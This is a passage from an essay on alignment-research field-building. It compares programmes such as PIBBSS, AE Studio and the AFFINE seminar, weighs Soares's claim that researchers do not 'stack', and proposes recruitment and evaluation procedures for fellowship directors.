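PIBBSS addresses the recruitment problem more directly by pairing researchers from other disciplines with alignment mentors. Its first fellowship, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology and two from economics. The fellows joined a six-week reading group on AI risk before the 12-week programme began.

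In a review of that summer, PIBBSS judged that six to ten of the fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. The programme had attracted few people from legal theory, political theory or the more theoretical parts of sociology and economics, which PIBBSS called a missed opportunity. Fellows also struggled to apply their knowledge to current machine-learning systems. Philosophers already share much of their vocabulary with agent foundations researchers, but applying evolutionary theory to neural network training required new concepts. Most of the fellows who succeeded already knew some machine learning.

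Because of their academic careers, fellows tended to aim for journal-style papers instead of forum posts, so other alignment researchers waited longer to see and criticise their ideas. A programme that recruits academics may therefore look less productive at first than one whose fellows write for the forums.

PIBBSS now has more than 73 alumni and accepts about 20 people per cohort. PIBBSS (2026), its first call for a winter cohort, lists political theory, linguistics, media studies and the humanities among the relevant fields for a fellowship in Cape Town that began in November. People from those fields may not join, so the mix of fellows would show whether recruitment has improved. The mentors still come from AI safety, so PIBBSS can bring new methods to a problem more easily than it can change which problems people study.

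AE Studio, a software consultancy that funds alignment research, looks for neglected ideas first and then finds people to test them. In *The Neglected Approaches Approach*, published in December 2023, it listed ten such ideas, including using brain–computer interfaces to map human values and copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy. It also invited ideas from people who had no time to pursue them. It now provides researchers with engineers, research management and computing power, so someone with an unusual theory doesn't also need to be a good programmer.

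The company justifies this with a calculation. If 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. The figure is lower if the approaches share assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of them can work, and that otherwise each has an independent 2% chance of being crucial. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is crucial falls to 43%. Someone also has to try all 100, and Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that only about 15 full-time staff work on the company's agenda.

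### A seminar that asked for no results

The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar held in the Czech Republic in spring 2026, tried to remove the pressure to publish. In Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), they asked for about $180,000 and said that they did not expect the seminar to produce promising research. They wanted participants to understand the alignment problem well enough to work on it later. Applicants needed strong technical skills but no knowledge of AI safety.

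Thirty people attended the seminar. Mentors gave talks and advice, but participants learned mostly from one another, using an app to show which topics they could explain. As a result, the seminar needed fewer mentors, and each participant encountered more than one view of the problem.

According to the organisers' retrospective, *AFFINE*, participants at first didn't believe that nobody would judge their output, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant recalled a compulsory session halfway through in which the organisers told everyone to stop concentrating on presentable results. The organisers found it worked best to say plainly that participants were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could finish in a month.

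A month after the seminar, participants rated it 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. These scores don't measure whether participants will develop new agendas. The organisers plan another seminar with less scheduled activity, as well as a longer fellowship.

Before AFFINE began, people disagreed about when to introduce newcomers to existing research. Johannes Mayer, who later became a mentor, objected on Manifund that newcomers often read papers or study mathematics to avoid the harder task of thinking about a problem with no obvious next step. Mateusz Bagiński, one of the organisers, replied that they need to know which ideas have failed and why, or they will repeat them. Both risks are real, and a programme can reduce them by asking people to write down their own ideas before they read other people's.

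### Whether more visions mean more progress

In a 2023 post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large will not finish in about a quarter of the time. He wrote that people with the vision to lead research usually start in a new direction. He saw no synergy between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and thought that John Wentworth, Shimi and Kosoy had each added another direction without speeding up the others. He thought assistants might make one of these leaders twice as fast, but not ten times as fast.

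Soares considered this a healthy way for a young field to develop, but also a reason to worry. In what he called a crappy toy model, each vision takes 30 years of work to succeed, so ten people pursuing ten different visions would need 30 years, as long as one person working alone.

Several commenters replied that nobody knows which paths will work or how long they are, so trying more of them raises the chance of finding a short one. One proposed a model in which each path takes 30 years on average and has the same chance of succeeding each year. Ten independent researchers would then wait an average of three years for the first success. Another pointed out that every path may also need some minimum time. The table combines the two ideas, keeping the average for a single path at 30 years.

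| Minimum time for any path | Average wait with one researcher | Average wait with ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 3 years |
| 15 years | 30 years | 16.5 years |
| 30 years (Soares's toy model) | 30 years | 30 years |

Soares's conclusion therefore depends on how much of the work people have to do in sequence. His model also leaves out the possibility that a path never succeeds. If most paths fail, extra visions raise the chance that at least one succeeds, even when they save no time.

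Other commenters disputed that the lack of stacking is inevitable. One blamed forum culture, where reinventing a concept is more fun and earns more karma than building on someone else's version. Another thought even failed visions help, because later researchers can see which directions people have explored and choose a better one. A third said many newcomers have their own ideas but believe, probably correctly, that they must fit into someone else's picture of alignment research to get paid.

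If Soares is right about the leading theorists, they have widened the field more than they have narrowed it. But he was describing people who were known for their own visions, so his list would not include newcomers who might have developed a vision of their own but joined an established agenda instead.

### A procedure for programme directors

A programme director should first decide how many places are for apprentices and how many are for people developing their own agendas. Because new agendas are rare, a cohort of 20 might reserve five places for the second group. The director should judge these five people separately, since they will probably have less to show after three months than the apprentices.

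Advertising on alignment forums mostly reaches people who already read them. To recruit for the reserved places, the director could choose two or three disciplines each year and pay someone from each to approach university departments and speak at conferences. PIBBSS found philosophers and physicists fairly easily, so most of this recruiting should focus on subjects such as law, political theory and sociology.

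Applicants should submit a one-page idea before they see the list of mentors. For the reserved places, reviewers should require good research skills but give no credit for experience related to existing streams or for references from AI safety organisations. They also need to test whether applicants can generate ideas and correct mistakes, two of the traits Shimi thought essential. They could send each applicant a strong objection to their idea and ask for a revised version a week later. Two reviewers from different agendas should read both versions, and an applicant should get a place if either reviewer is enthusiastic.

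The programme can then introduce existing research in stages. In the first few days, fellows would explain their ideas to one another. Over the next two weeks, they would read the best case for and against each main approach, then decide whether to keep, change or drop their own idea. Anyone whose project involves trained models should learn the basics of machine learning before arriving. Nobody has tested this order against starting with the literature, so a programme with enough fellows could try both.

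Each person in a reserved place needs a generalist who meets them every week, as Shimi did, and a specialist who looks for errors but does not choose the topic. Apprentices already have a specialist, so they would benefit more from a monthly conversation with someone from a different agenda. The programme should also arrange at least a year of further support for the most promising new ideas. Otherwise, fellows may have to join an established agenda to earn a living just as their own ideas become worth testing.

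### Recording what graduates go on to study

Graduates often work on their mentors' topics, but this doesn't prove that the mentors influenced them, because fellows choose mentors who share their interests. To separate influence from prior interest, a programme should record:

- the idea each applicant submitted before seeing the list of mentors
- how applicants and mentors ranked one another
- the projects each mentor offered, and who proposed the one the fellow worked on
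- the agenda of each mentor's papers from the previous two years
- the agenda of each graduate's work after one and three years, and whether the mentor was a co-author
- the same follow-up for people who left the field or narrowly missed a place

Garg's collection of fellowship projects covers part of what mentors offer, but it would need to be linked to graduates' later work. People who don't know who trained whom should assign agenda labels from a fixed list.

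The rankings also make a fair experiment possible. Suppose that 100 fellows would be equally happy with either of two mentors from different agendas, and the programme assigns each one by coin toss. Three years later, 50 work on their mentor's agenda, 20 on the other mentor's, and 30 on something else. If mentors had no influence, the first two numbers would each be about 35, so a gap this large would be strong evidence of influence, while a split of 40 and 30 could easily be chance.

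Even strong influence from mentors would not narrow the field if their own agendas were varied enough. The programme should therefore also calculate the effective number of agendas twice, first for the ideas in fellows' applications and then for their work three years later. If this number falls much more for fellows than for similar applicants who narrowly missed a place, the programme is probably narrowing what its fellows study.
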